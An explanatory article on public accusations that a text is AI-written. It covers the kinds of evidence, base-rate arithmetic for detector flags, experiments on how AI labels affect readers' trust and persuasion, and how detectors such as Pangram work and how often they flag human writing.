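# Accusing opponents of using AI: how the charge is made, tested and abused

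## What an AI accusation claims and what would prove it

An AI accusation is a public claim that an AI system made a text, image or recording, used to discredit the work or its author. Students, novelists, columnists, scientists and officials have faced such accusations since ChatGPT's release in 2022. Some accusations are true and backed by evidence that others can check, some are false, and many are never settled. A person caught on a real recording can also benefit by falsely calling it AI-made, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

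A typical case began on 15 August 2026, when Zvezdelina Stankova, who teaches mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, published an opinion piece in the San Francisco Standard. She argued that Berkeley admits students who cannot do middle-school mathematics, and people used the piece in a long dispute over the university's refusal to consider admission test scores. Then someone ran it through Pangram, an AI detector (software that estimates from the wording alone whether AI wrote a text), which rated it roughly 33% AI-generated or AI-assisted. A Berkeley law professor's post about the result drew close to three million views on X (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners*), and discussion shifted from mathematics to who had written the piece. Stankova replied that she had used AI to help edit it and that about 80 hours of the work were her own.

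Even if the accusation is entirely true, it has no bearing on how many Berkeley students struggle with middle-school mathematics. In *Crisis Construction*, Bello attacks the same testing campaign without raising the question of authorship. Bello grants that one campus found a real but narrow problem in placing students in mathematics courses, but argues that the campaign's policy conclusion goes beyond what the data can support, an objection readers can check against the data.

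### Three charges in one sentence

"AI wrote this" can mean that the named author did not write the text, that the content is unreliable, or that the author spent no effort on it and does not mean it. Accusers seldom specify which.

Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, makes only the authorship charge, that presenting AI writing as your own work is a form of fraud. Whitcomb does not mind if people enjoy AI writing, and allows that a machine might produce a masterpiece. Newspapers disagree on how much authorship matters. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, reports that in August 2026 the Financial Times put a disclaimer on a Harvard professor's opinion piece because his use of AI broke its guidelines. Less than two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had produced with an AI tool, saying it was his "genuine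 opinion". That defence answers the charge that Druckenmiller did not mean what the column said, but not the charge that he presented AI writing as his own.

Whether authorship affects the truth of a text depends on what readers have to take on trust. A reply to *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, compared two cases (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots). The first is a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, which concerns whole numbers. The second is a collection of first-person accounts of human rights abuses by Vietnam veterans. If both turn out to be AI output, the number is still a valid counterexample, but the accounts are worthless. Most opinion writing mixes the two kinds of material. Stankova's headline began "I teach calculus at Berkeley", and what she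 reports from her own classroom depends on her having seen it, but any published figures she cites don't.

The charge of unreliability is more directly about truth, because language models do make things up. Tobitt's list includes a false quote that the New York Times attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader. But the charge is a reason to check, and once somebody has checked the quotation, the result settles whether it is real, regardless of who or what wrote the sentence. The charge is also losing force. Richard Borcherds, a Berkeley mathematician and Fields medallist who has stopped marking homework for correctness, told the California Post that obvious AI mistakes are becoming rarer (Greenwood, 2026, *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*).

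TsviBT (2025) makes the fullest case for the charge of not meaning it in the LessWrong essay. TsviBT argues that when a person asserts something, listeners assume the person believes it for decent reasons, is staking some reputation on it, and will be available for follow-up questions. Listeners need these assurances because most of what people tell each other is hard to verify independently. TsviBT describes a sentence from a language model as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", so when someone posts it under their own name, readers have nobody to question.

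The replies contain two serious objections. Several readers pointed out that much writing is about the world, and said they care more about whether it is accurate than who produced it; one added that judging words by the process behind them would make ad hominem attacks respectable. The second objection is that a person can read a machine's draft, check it and sign it, which puts their own reputation at stake. TsviBT anticipates this and replies that anyone who had really investigated the matter could write something better unaided. A commenter called that false, since making prose readable is a separate skill that not everybody has. The commenter seems right, and if so the third charge holds against people who post what they have not thought through, whatever tool they used.

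None of the three charges refutes an argument, even when true, because a reader can find a false premise or a bad step without knowing who wrote it. A true charge can remove a reason for trust, which matters a great deal when the reader had nothing else to go on.

### Cheap to write, costly to answer

Accusers have a better reason than any of this to care about a text's origin. In *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, a discussion among developers of the programming language Swift, one participant observed that people are always tempted to say convincing things they cannot back up, but that conscience and fear for their reputation stop most of them. A language model has no reputation to lose. It also produces text much faster than a person can, so a critic may spend an afternoon refuting what someone else generated in a minute. TsviBT concludes that nobody owes such text a reply.

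SocArXiv, an online archive of social science papers, stopped taking most new submissions about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that this was partly to ease the burden on the moderators who read submissions. Because the pause was based on topic, it would also have excluded papers about AI that were written without it.

The cost argument justifies declining to read a text, but not claiming that the unread text is wrong. It is weaker when a known person will answer for the text. It does little to support Stankova's accusers, who could have questioned a named professor and spent plenty of time discussing her.

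### Written, edited or checked

Many disputes about AI use are about which kind of use took place. In an AI-written text, the model produced the wording. In an AI-edited text, a person wrote a draft and the model changed its wording. In an AI-checked text, the model listed errors or objections, and the writer made every change.

LessWrong made these distinctions in a March 2026 rule, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors there must put "LLM output" in labelled blocks. The term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person then revised it, and text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited. It excludes light editing, as well as facts and arguments that an author found with a model's help, provided the author borrows none of the model's language. The moderators say they included heavy editing because models swap words and add qualifiers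 in ways that change the meaning, so an author asked about a sentence may discover that they do not believe it.

The rule's footnote on how much editing counts as substantial reads "We'll know it when we see it." One moderator put the line somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. The researcher Neel Nanda promptly tested this with his own writing. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn the audio into prose in his style, and edits the result, and he feared he would have to label several of his widely read posts as machine output. The moderators told him the posts were fine, partly because the site's detector had scored them at zero. One of them added the condition that Nanda should not be worried that, if a reader asked why he was so confident of some claim, he would find he didn't endorse it.

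*This Essay is 10% AI Generated* (Danco, 2026) is at the other extreme. Danco typed every word himself but credited a chatbot with a tenth of the authorship because he had discussed the ideas with it. Under LessWrong's rule, the essay contains no AI output. Stankova's piece is in the disputed middle. By her own account it was "AI-assisted", but most of the people who shared the 33% figure wrote as though it meant something worse.

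### Kinds of evidence

Evidence for an accusation is stronger if it would be unlikely to turn up when the accusation is false, and if a third party can check it. By those standards, a confession is the strongest evidence, followed by leftover traces of AI use, drafting history, detector scores and readers' impressions.

People rarely confess to something that will lose them work unless they did it. Alex Preston, an author and freelance journalist, admitted using AI on a book review that the New York Times published in January 2026. A reader had noticed that it shared phrases and full paragraphs with an earlier review in the Guardian (Kavanagh, 2026, *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review*). But a confession proves only what the person admits to, which in Stankova's case was editing.

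A leftover trace is something a chatbot leaves in a document, such as a software tag or a reference to a study that does not exist. Anyone can look for the study. Anyone could also check the matching paragraphs in Preston's review, but those proved only copying, and it was his admission that showed he had used AI. A trace shows that a chatbot contributed to some part of the document, but not how much of the rest it wrote.

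Drafting history means earlier versions, notes and the record of changes that a word processor keeps. It is more useful for proving AI use than for disproving it. In *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, Friedman (2026) describes an author whose agent dropped her after a publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram. She produced 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans, but the suspicion remained. Friedman argues that a writer can give exactly such materials to a chatbot and have it repair the plot or pacing, so even extensive notes are compatible with heavy AI use. Early drafts can also count against a writer. The novelist Thélyson Orélien's Canadian publisher dropped him after finding evidence of AI use in his.

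Drafts rank above detector scans here because they at least record how the text was written, while a detector has only the finished wording. Friedman would trust a paid Pangram scan of a whole manuscript over a folder of drafts, which is a defensible view for book-length texts. The percentage in a result such as "100% AI" is the share of the text that the software attributes to AI, but many people mistake it for the probability that the verdict is right. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer describes being accused of using AI, which he denied, over a passage of about 300 words that Pangram rated 100% AI with high confidence. When he submitted the whole essay of some 5,000 words, including that passage, Pangram rated it 100% human, also with high confidence. Danco tested some of his own posts from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and several were rated 70 to 75% AI.

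Alexios Mantzarlis, who tests AI detectors for the publication Indicator, told the Reuters Institute that Pangram is probably solid when applied to thousands of articles, but that he is extremely worried about its use in individual cases. To investigate a single reporter, he would run several detectors and treat them as only one part of the inquiry. An editor can also compare the reporter's older articles with the one in question and ask for a document history.

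A reader's impression is the weakest evidence. The phrases people take for signs of AI come from human prose in the training data, or from the preferences of the human reviewers who helped to tune the model, so some people write that way unaided. In *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, Mingay, a lecturer who had been about to report a student, now calls the ability to spot AI text an "illusion" after being falsely accused.

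### From a flag to a probability

A detector's false positive rate, f, is the share of human-written texts that it labels as AI-written. It catches a share, s, of AI-written texts, and the share it misses is its false negative rate. An accused writer needs to know the chance that a flagged text is AI-written. That chance depends on f, s and the base rate, b, which is the share of AI-written texts in the pool from which the accused text came.

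Correct flags make up s·b of the pool. People wrote the other 1−b, and the detector wrongly flags a share f of those, which adds f·(1−b). Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the chance P:

P = s·b / (s·b + f·(1−b))

A hypothetical detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It checks two pools of 10,000 texts each.

| Base rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | P |
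|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 47.6% |

The software is identical in both rows. In the second pool a flagged author is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

Real base rates are hard to find. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reports that Pangram labelled 10 of 310 guest columns in three leading American newspapers as at least 80% AI, and another 40 as partly AI. The ten are about 3% of the columns, but that count includes the detector's errors. At the invented 1% rate, about three of the ten would be false flags. In a survey of more than 95,000 American students that Greenwood cites, 9% reported using AI to cheat. That figure relies on students admitting it, and it is a share of students, whereas the formula uses a share of essays.

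When b is small, P depends mostly on f. If the invented detector wrongly flagged only one human text in 10,000, P in the second pool would rise from 47.6% to 98.9%. According to deBoer, that error rate is close to what Pangram claims for academic essays. So the title of Health Nerd (2026), *Most People Flagged By Pangram Are Using AI To Write*, could well be correct. Even then, some people would be wrongly accused, like the 50 in the first pool in the table.

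The formula also assumes one test per text, but accusers sometimes run more. deBoer worries that people will cut up essays that pass as a whole and look for a piece that fails. His own accused post had thirty paragraphs. If the hypothetical detector checked each one separately, with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, it would have about a 26% chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

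## Experiments on readers who are told that a text is AI-written

Wrongly labeling a text as AI-written harms the writer only if the label makes readers think less of the text or the writer. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested how the label affects readers' opinion of the text, and deliberately included false labels. In 2023 they showed 1,976 Americans 16 news headlines formatted as Facebook posts, without naming the outlet. Half of the stories were true. People had written half of the headlines, and ChatGPT had written the rest from the full articles. Different groups saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on different headlines, and one group saw it on several that people had written. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how likely they were to share it, from 1 to 6.

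The label lowered the ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.17 points. It lowered the ratings of human-written headlines by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on which unlabelled headlines served as the comparison. The effect was therefore about the same whether the label was correct or false. It was also about the same for true and false stories.

These losses are small. Participants who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, and ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals. Labeling a false headline "false" lowered its ratings by 0.56 points. The AI label lowered the accuracy ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points, roughly canceling their advantage over the human originals.

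In March 2024 Altay and Gilardi ran a second study with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom first read a definition of the label. The label had no statistically significant effect when it was defined to mean that AI had only improved the clarity and style of a journalist's article, or had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. When it was defined to mean that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, ratings fell about as much as among readers given no definition. Readers who see a label without a definition apparently assume the most extreme kind of AI use, so they may judge someone like Stankova, who admitted only to editing with AI, as if AI had done all the work.

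### Trust in the author

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied trust in people and firms that used AI, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell in every experiment, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as a statement that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output, did not prevent the drop.

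That last result seems to conflict with Altay and Gilardi's, whose readers forgave light use of AI, most likely because the two teams asked about different things. Polishing a sentence with software has little bearing on whether the news in it is true, but readers may still see it as a shortcut by the person who signed it. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar penalty in 2026, in an experiment with 547 people, both for messages written entirely by AI and for messages it had only helped with.

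In two studies reported in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025), 399 people read short fictional scenarios about messages. A label saying that AI had helped made a message weaker evidence of the sender's character, so a thoughtful note would earn its sender less credit. The label did not necessarily make the sender look bad.

Fame gives little protection against the reputational damage of using AI. In research that Florida International University reported in 2026 on reactions to a composer who had used AI, participants who were told that the composer was Hans Zimmer assumed he had done more of the work himself than an unknown student would have, but his reputation still suffered.

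### Agreement with the argument

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured whether readers changed their minds. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read a message arguing for it, and rated their support again. The researchers picked policies on which few people have firm views, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author.

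Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that rise, to how accurate readers thought the message was, or to whether they would share it. Disbelief in the AI label does not explain this, because 94.6% of the people who saw it believed the label. The table gives the difference in persuasion for several comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data).

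| Comparison | Difference, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to +0.80 |
| AI label against human label, without readers who disbelieved their label | −1.82 | −3.74 to +0.10 |
| AI label against human label, older readers | −3.13 | −5.80 to −0.46 |

Gallegos and colleagues consider the first row the most relevant to labelling laws, under which human writing would normally carry no label. The second row fits an accusation better, because an accused text usually has a person's name on it already. In that row, the data are consistent with a loss of up to 2.89 points, about 30% of the average gain. Older readers responded significantly worse to the AI label, even after a correction for testing several groups. The experiment makes it unlikely that an accusation would lead most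 readers to discard an argument, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

Rae (2024), in *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions*, gave participants human-written news, travel, health and joke items and told them that the creator was a human, a human with AI assistance, or an AI. When participants thought AI was involved, they felt more negatively about the creator and were less satisfied, but their judgments of the content did not change. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a similar result by Böhm and colleagues. Their participants thought a source was less competent when they learned it was an AI, but they rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

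Both results can be true because readers can weigh an argument's reasons even after they stop trusting its author, as with the Collatz counterexample. A headline contains no reasons to weigh, only a claim that something happened. Altay and Gilardi had also left out the outlet, so the label was almost the only clue to the source. They cite an American study by Toff and Simon that supports this explanation. AI labels made full news articles seem less trustworthy, but the effect was much smaller when readers could see which sources the AI had used.

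Images are closer to headlines in this respect, because people use them as evidence that a scene took place. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, a measure of the spread in people's answers.

Some findings fit this account less well. Teigen and colleagues, whose work *Persuasion with Large Language Models* also covers, found that people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written than when they were labeled as human-written, especially if the human was described as an expert. But an argument may still change the attitudes of people who rate it as unpersuasive. Gallegos and colleagues point to earlier work in which ratings of political content did not reliably track its effect on attitudes.

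In a study by Ballot and colleagues, however, the supposed source did affect how far people changed their minds. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review of the medical literature, 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, but it fell further when they thought they were talking to a person. The supposed source may have mattered here because the other party's sincerity matters more in a conversation than in a printed argument.

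Other experiments have found even smaller effects than Altay and Gilardi did. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites work by Li and Yang, who put AI labels on AI-generated misinformation and on human writing and found no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility. Because the effects are only two or three percentage points, it is unsurprising that some studies detect one and others do not.

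### From a label to an accusation

In most of these experiments, readers learn of the AI use from a neutral label or from the author. An accusation comes from someone who may want to win an argument. It also implies that the author hid something, and the author can deny the charge. Schilke and Reimann come closest to testing the effect of an accusation. They found that trust falls further when a third party exposes the AI use, for instance with an AI detector, than when the user admits it. Schilke told Ober that exposure is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". In their own article, which the University of Arizona carries, the two researchers write that someone who has used AI can disclose it and lose trust, or stay silent and risk losing more.

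People exposed in that way did use AI. No published experiment appears to have tested how readers respond to a hostile accusation against an innocent author, or whether a denial repairs the damage. The suggestion of concealment should make such an accusation more damaging than a label, as Schilke and Reimann's result implies. But readers might discount it because it comes from an obvious opponent or because such charges have become common and abusive, which could make it less damaging. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) analysed 25 million comments on the forums Reddit and Hacker News from 2023 to 2026, and found that the share of AI accusations using a pejorative label had risen more than tenfold.

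Readers have often finished a text and formed a view of its author before anyone accuses the author of using AI. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) tested this situation. Its 261 participants read a text and rated its fictitious author, then learned that AI had been involved and answered the same questions again. Their ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence and likability fell.

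An accuser may also raise a doubt that readers would not have had. Zhu and Molnar tested whether people suspect AI use in everyday messages, starting with 647 American adults who read a hypothetical email. PsyPost, summarizing the result, called people "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in such messages. Readers of policy messages may be more suspicious. Among participants in the Gallegos study who saw no label, 31% thought AI had written the message and 39% thought a person had.

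In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman studied how suspicion of AI use relates to readers' judgments of human writing. In three experiments with 334, 334 and 272 Americans, each participant read press releases by four fictional freelancers who, the researchers warned, might have used AI. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers replaced some common words with rarer ones in half of them to arouse suspicion. Participants who felt sure that a person had written the text put their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at around 75 out of 100, compared with about 40 among those who felt sure that AI had written it.

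That gap is far bigger than any label effect, and it probably exaggerates the effect of suspicion. Participants decided for themselves whom to suspect, so some may have suspected AI because they found a press release clumsy. They suspected men more often than women, attributing 42.2% of the samples under men's names to AI and 35.3% of those under women's. They also attributed 42.0% of samples to AI when the freelancer had an East Asian name and photograph, compared with 35.1% for white Americans. The difference between Black and white freelancers was not significant.

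For scientists, the nearest evidence comes from *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), in which 69 readers with machine-learning expertise rated three versions of research abstracts: the human original, one edited by a model, and one a model had written from the paper. Some readers knew which was which and others had to guess. The readers rated the edited abstracts highest, but their often mistaken beliefs about AI involvement also influenced their ratings. An accuser might therefore lower a paper's standing by changing what readers believe about how it was written, although nobody in the experiment accused a named scientist.

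Politicians may have more to lose. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites research in which citizens valued authenticity in politicians more than competence and even integrity, and suggests that artificial text may make politicians seem less authentic. The prediction is reasonable, but the experiments on politicians who dismiss a real scandal as fake do not test it.

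### What audiences say they accept

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. According to MediaPost's *Leaning Into AI*, only 12% were comfortable with news produced entirely by AI, and 21% with AI news that had a "human in the loop". Yet the Reuters Institute reports that a third were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article. People seem to object less to AI writing the text than to news made without human involvement, which fits Altay and Gilardi's finding that readers rate a headline lower only when they think AI did everything.

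Readers' stated discomfort is a poor guide to how far their belief will fall. In Altay and Gilardi's first study, 62.3% of participants thought the labels would make headlines seem less true to them, but the measured drop was only a few percentage points. Readers also ask for disclosures that may lower their trust in the author. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested news articles with no AI disclosure, a single line or a detailed one. Around two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version, and the study found that only some kinds of disclosure lower trust.

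These attitudes may change as more people use the tools themselves. The Altay and Gallegos experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and MediaPost reports that 61% of survey respondents had used generative AI, up from 40% a year earlier. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty for disclosure will fade. Even the frequent AI users among their participants trusted other users less, so familiarity alone may not remove the penalty.

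## AI detectors: how they work and how often they flag human writing

An accuser who wants more than a reader's suspicion usually pastes the text into an AI detector and posts the result. The result's value as evidence depends on how the detector works, and detection methods have changed a great deal since 2023.

### Scoring predictability

The first widely used detectors measured perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts the words of a text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "I'm going to take my dog for a", in an example from the detector company Pangram, "walk" gets a high probability and "harbinger" almost none. A perplexity detector goes through a text of n words, looks up the probability p that the model gave to each word the writer actually chose, and combines them:

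perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If every word in a text has a probability of 1 in 10, the text's perplexity is 10, and if every word has a probability of 1 in 50, it is 50. Chatbots tend to produce probable words, so the detector flags texts whose perplexity is below a cut-off. Some detectors also used burstiness, which Pangram's *How does AI detection work?* defines as the change in perplexity across a document.

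Perplexity detectors can flag human writing because people write predictable sentences too. People writing in a second language have fewer words and constructions to choose from and tend to pick the common ones, and so do people writing plain reports. The detectors also flag famous texts. The Declaration of Independence appeared thousands of times in training data, so language models easily predict each next word, and the detectors label it AI-generated.

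In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, against about 5% of the American ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. An accuser who tried all seven could therefore have found a flag for almost any of the TOEFL essays.

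To test whether vocabulary was the cause, the researchers asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays a native speaker's word choices, and the false positive rate fell to 11.8%. When they had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, the rate for those essays rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. So rewriting an essay with a chatbot could make these detectors less likely to flag it as AI-written.

The samples were small, and the TOEFL essays all came from one Chinese educational forum. But Liang and colleagues also studied 1,574 papers submitted before ChatGPT's release and accepted by a machine-learning conference. They found that abstracts from countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review scores. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, replied that it found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in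 texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

### Training on human texts and their doubles

Pangram, which Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded in 2023, uses a classifier instead of perplexity. A classifier of this kind is a neural network that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. The company starts with human texts from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots were common. For each one, a language model writes a text of the same length, tone and topic, and the classifier learns to tell the two apart. Without this pairing, the human examples might be mostly diaries and the AI examples mostly essays, and the classifier could score well by learning the difference between diaries and essays.

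A classifier trained this way soon gets the easy cases right and then stops improving. *Pangram Text Technical Report* (2024) states that adding more randomly chosen examples stopped helping past a certain point. So the engineers run the classifier over large collections of human writing, add the texts it wrongly flags to the training set and retrain it, repeating this for several cycles. This process, called hard negative mining, accounts for much of Pangram's low false positive rate.

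The May 2026 version of Pangram, 3.3, split each document into segments of roughly 150 to 350 words and gave each segment a score between 0 and 1. According to its model card, *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), a score up to 0.25 is labelled human, 0.25 to 0.5 lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 moderately AI-assisted, and anything higher AI. If a detector requires a higher score before calling a text AI, it flags less human writing but misses more AI writing. Pangram also shifts its scores towards the human side to avoid false positives.

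Pangram 4, released in July 2026, analyses text in finer detail. According to the summary of its model card in Utomo (2026), *Pangram 4*, the software reads a document in overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimates whether each token is human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. It averages the estimates where windows overlap, then smooths the labels into passages of about two sentences or more. A document counts as human if at least 90% of its characters are in human passages, as AI if at least 80% are in AI-generated passages, and as mixed otherwise.

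The classifier never gives a reason that a reader could check. A plagiarism checker shows the source that the writer copied. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that an AI detector has no such source to show and gives only a label and a score.

### What "54% AI" means

Pangram's public result page for one memorandum labels 54% of the text as likely AI-generated. Like the "100% AI" in deBoer's case, this figure is a share of the text, not a probability. It doesn't measure how much of the work the memo's signer did, and the remaining 46% may include AI-generated text that the detector missed.

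The word "confidence" beside a result causes a similar misunderstanding. Utomo explains that in Pangram 4 it describes how strongly the model favours one labelling over the alternatives. The company states that it is not a calibrated probability, so "high" does not mean the result is right 95% of the time, or any other specific percentage.

Even when read as a share of the text, the percentage can be badly wrong. deBoer added 71 words from ChatGPT to 239 words he had written in 2017. About 23% of the result was AI writing, but Pangram rated it 100% AI with high confidence. He tried dozens of such mixtures and never got an intermediate figure. One of Pangram's founders replied that version 3.3 judged a whole segment at once, so 50 AI-written words could cause a 200-word segment to be labelled entirely AI, and promised changes. The finer labelling in Pangram 4 is meant to fix this. *Claiming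 to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes more generally that such percentages are detector outputs, and that nobody has independently established that they measure the share of AI-generated text.

Stankova's 33% figure combined AI-generated and AI-assisted text. It would therefore fit someone who wrote everything and had software edit a third of it about as well as someone who had a chatbot write a third.

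### How often the detectors are wrong

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and a free one trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The two University of Chicago researchers took 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and had four language models each write a counterpart to every text. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human texts, OriginalityAI 0.11% and GPTZero 0.71%. The free detector flagged 95%, so a trained classifier is not necessarily better than a perplexity score.

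They also let each detector use the threshold that best separated human from AI texts in each genre, which gave the following false positive rates.

| Genre | Average words | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.45% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0.00% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| News | 460 | 0.08% | 0.26% | 1.00% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.50% |
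| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.75% | 2.18% | 1.00% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.50% | 1.70% | 2.38% |

Short texts produce more errors. Under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of Amazon reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews, though the researchers had only about 160 human texts that short. Pangram's error rates for reviews are also higher here than an ordinary user would see, because the threshold that best separated human from AI reviews was below 0.01, so almost any hint of AI counted as a flag.

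A university worried about false accusations needs a different threshold from a website with many fake reviews, and a score of 0.5 means something different in each detector. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest first setting a policy cap, the highest false positive rate considered tolerable, then adjusting every detector's threshold to stay within it and comparing how many AI texts each one misses. The ranges below cover the four language models.

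| Cap on false positives | Missed by Pangram | Missed by OriginalityAI | Missed by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10–0.35% | 0.8–23.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.30% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.2–2.9% |

About 0.7% of the human texts received GPTZero's very highest scores. Any threshold that avoids flagging them flags nothing at all, so GPTZero misses all AI text under the stricter cap on false positives.

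Pangram does extremely well by this measure, but the test has two limitations. The human texts came from public datasets, so a detector may have been trained on some of them. And 1,992 texts are too few to test a claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, because a single false flag would produce a rate of 0.05%. Even if a detector makes no errors on n texts, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 1,992 texts, that is 0.15%, or roughly 1 in 660. Confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes around 30,000 texts without an error.

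Pangram's own tests are larger. The company usually claims a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, but *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate of 0.0041%, based on 41 errors in a million English texts. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* gives this as one false flag per 24,000 documents.

Later outside checks found similar rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 control web pages from crawls it treated as free of machine text, and the detector flagged two. That is about 1 in 10,000, although with so few errors the true rate could be about three times as high. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, so the true rate could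 be as high as 0.11%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a false positive rate of zero for both Pangram and GPTZero, but it tested 200 texts, which by the 3/n rule excludes only rates above 1.5%.

Specialised detectors may not keep their lead over general-purpose language models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), the detector Pangram 4.1 flagged no human writing as AI and caught 96.7% of fully AI documents, but general-purpose models that the researchers only asked to judge the texts also produced few false positives. Models that scored higher on general capability tended to judge the texts better (a correlation of 0.94).

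For ordinary prose of a few hundred words or more, the evidence roughly supports Pangram's claim. It is much more common for AI text to be labelled human. In the study of abstracts, Pangram labelled 26.5% of the AI-rewritten ones in the social sciences as fully human, and 45.2% in the health sciences. These rates depended heavily on which language model did the rewriting. AI-written mathematics is even harder to detect. According to *SnapJudge* (2026), EditLens, the published method on which Pangram 3 draws, caught about a quarter of AI-written mathematical prose and did not work on proofs.

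Alexios Mantzarlis found a larger gap in Pangram's detection in a test for Indicator. He assembled 588 AI-generated texts that he expected to be difficult for Pangram, and it classified 86% of them as human. Mantzarlis was still fairly impressed by Pangram's overall performance. Because all the texts were AI-generated, the test doesn't measure how often Pangram falsely flags human writing. It does show that a clean scan is weak evidence that someone didn't use AI if they had a motive to hide it.

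### Which label counts as an accusation

A false positive rate also depends on which results count as positive. According to company figures reported by The Decoder, Pangram 3.0 labeled 1 in 15,000 human essays fully AI-generated, 1 in 7,500 moderately AI-assisted and 1 in 700 slightly AI-assisted. In total, about 1 human essay in 630 got some label other than fully human. An accuser who posts any trace of AI as proof is quoting the 1 in 15,000 rate when the 1 in 630 rate applies.

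*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on university admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI". Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" results also counted as AI use, and GPTZero's was about ten times higher when "mixed" results counted and low-confidence results were accepted.

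### Second-language, formulaic and edited writing

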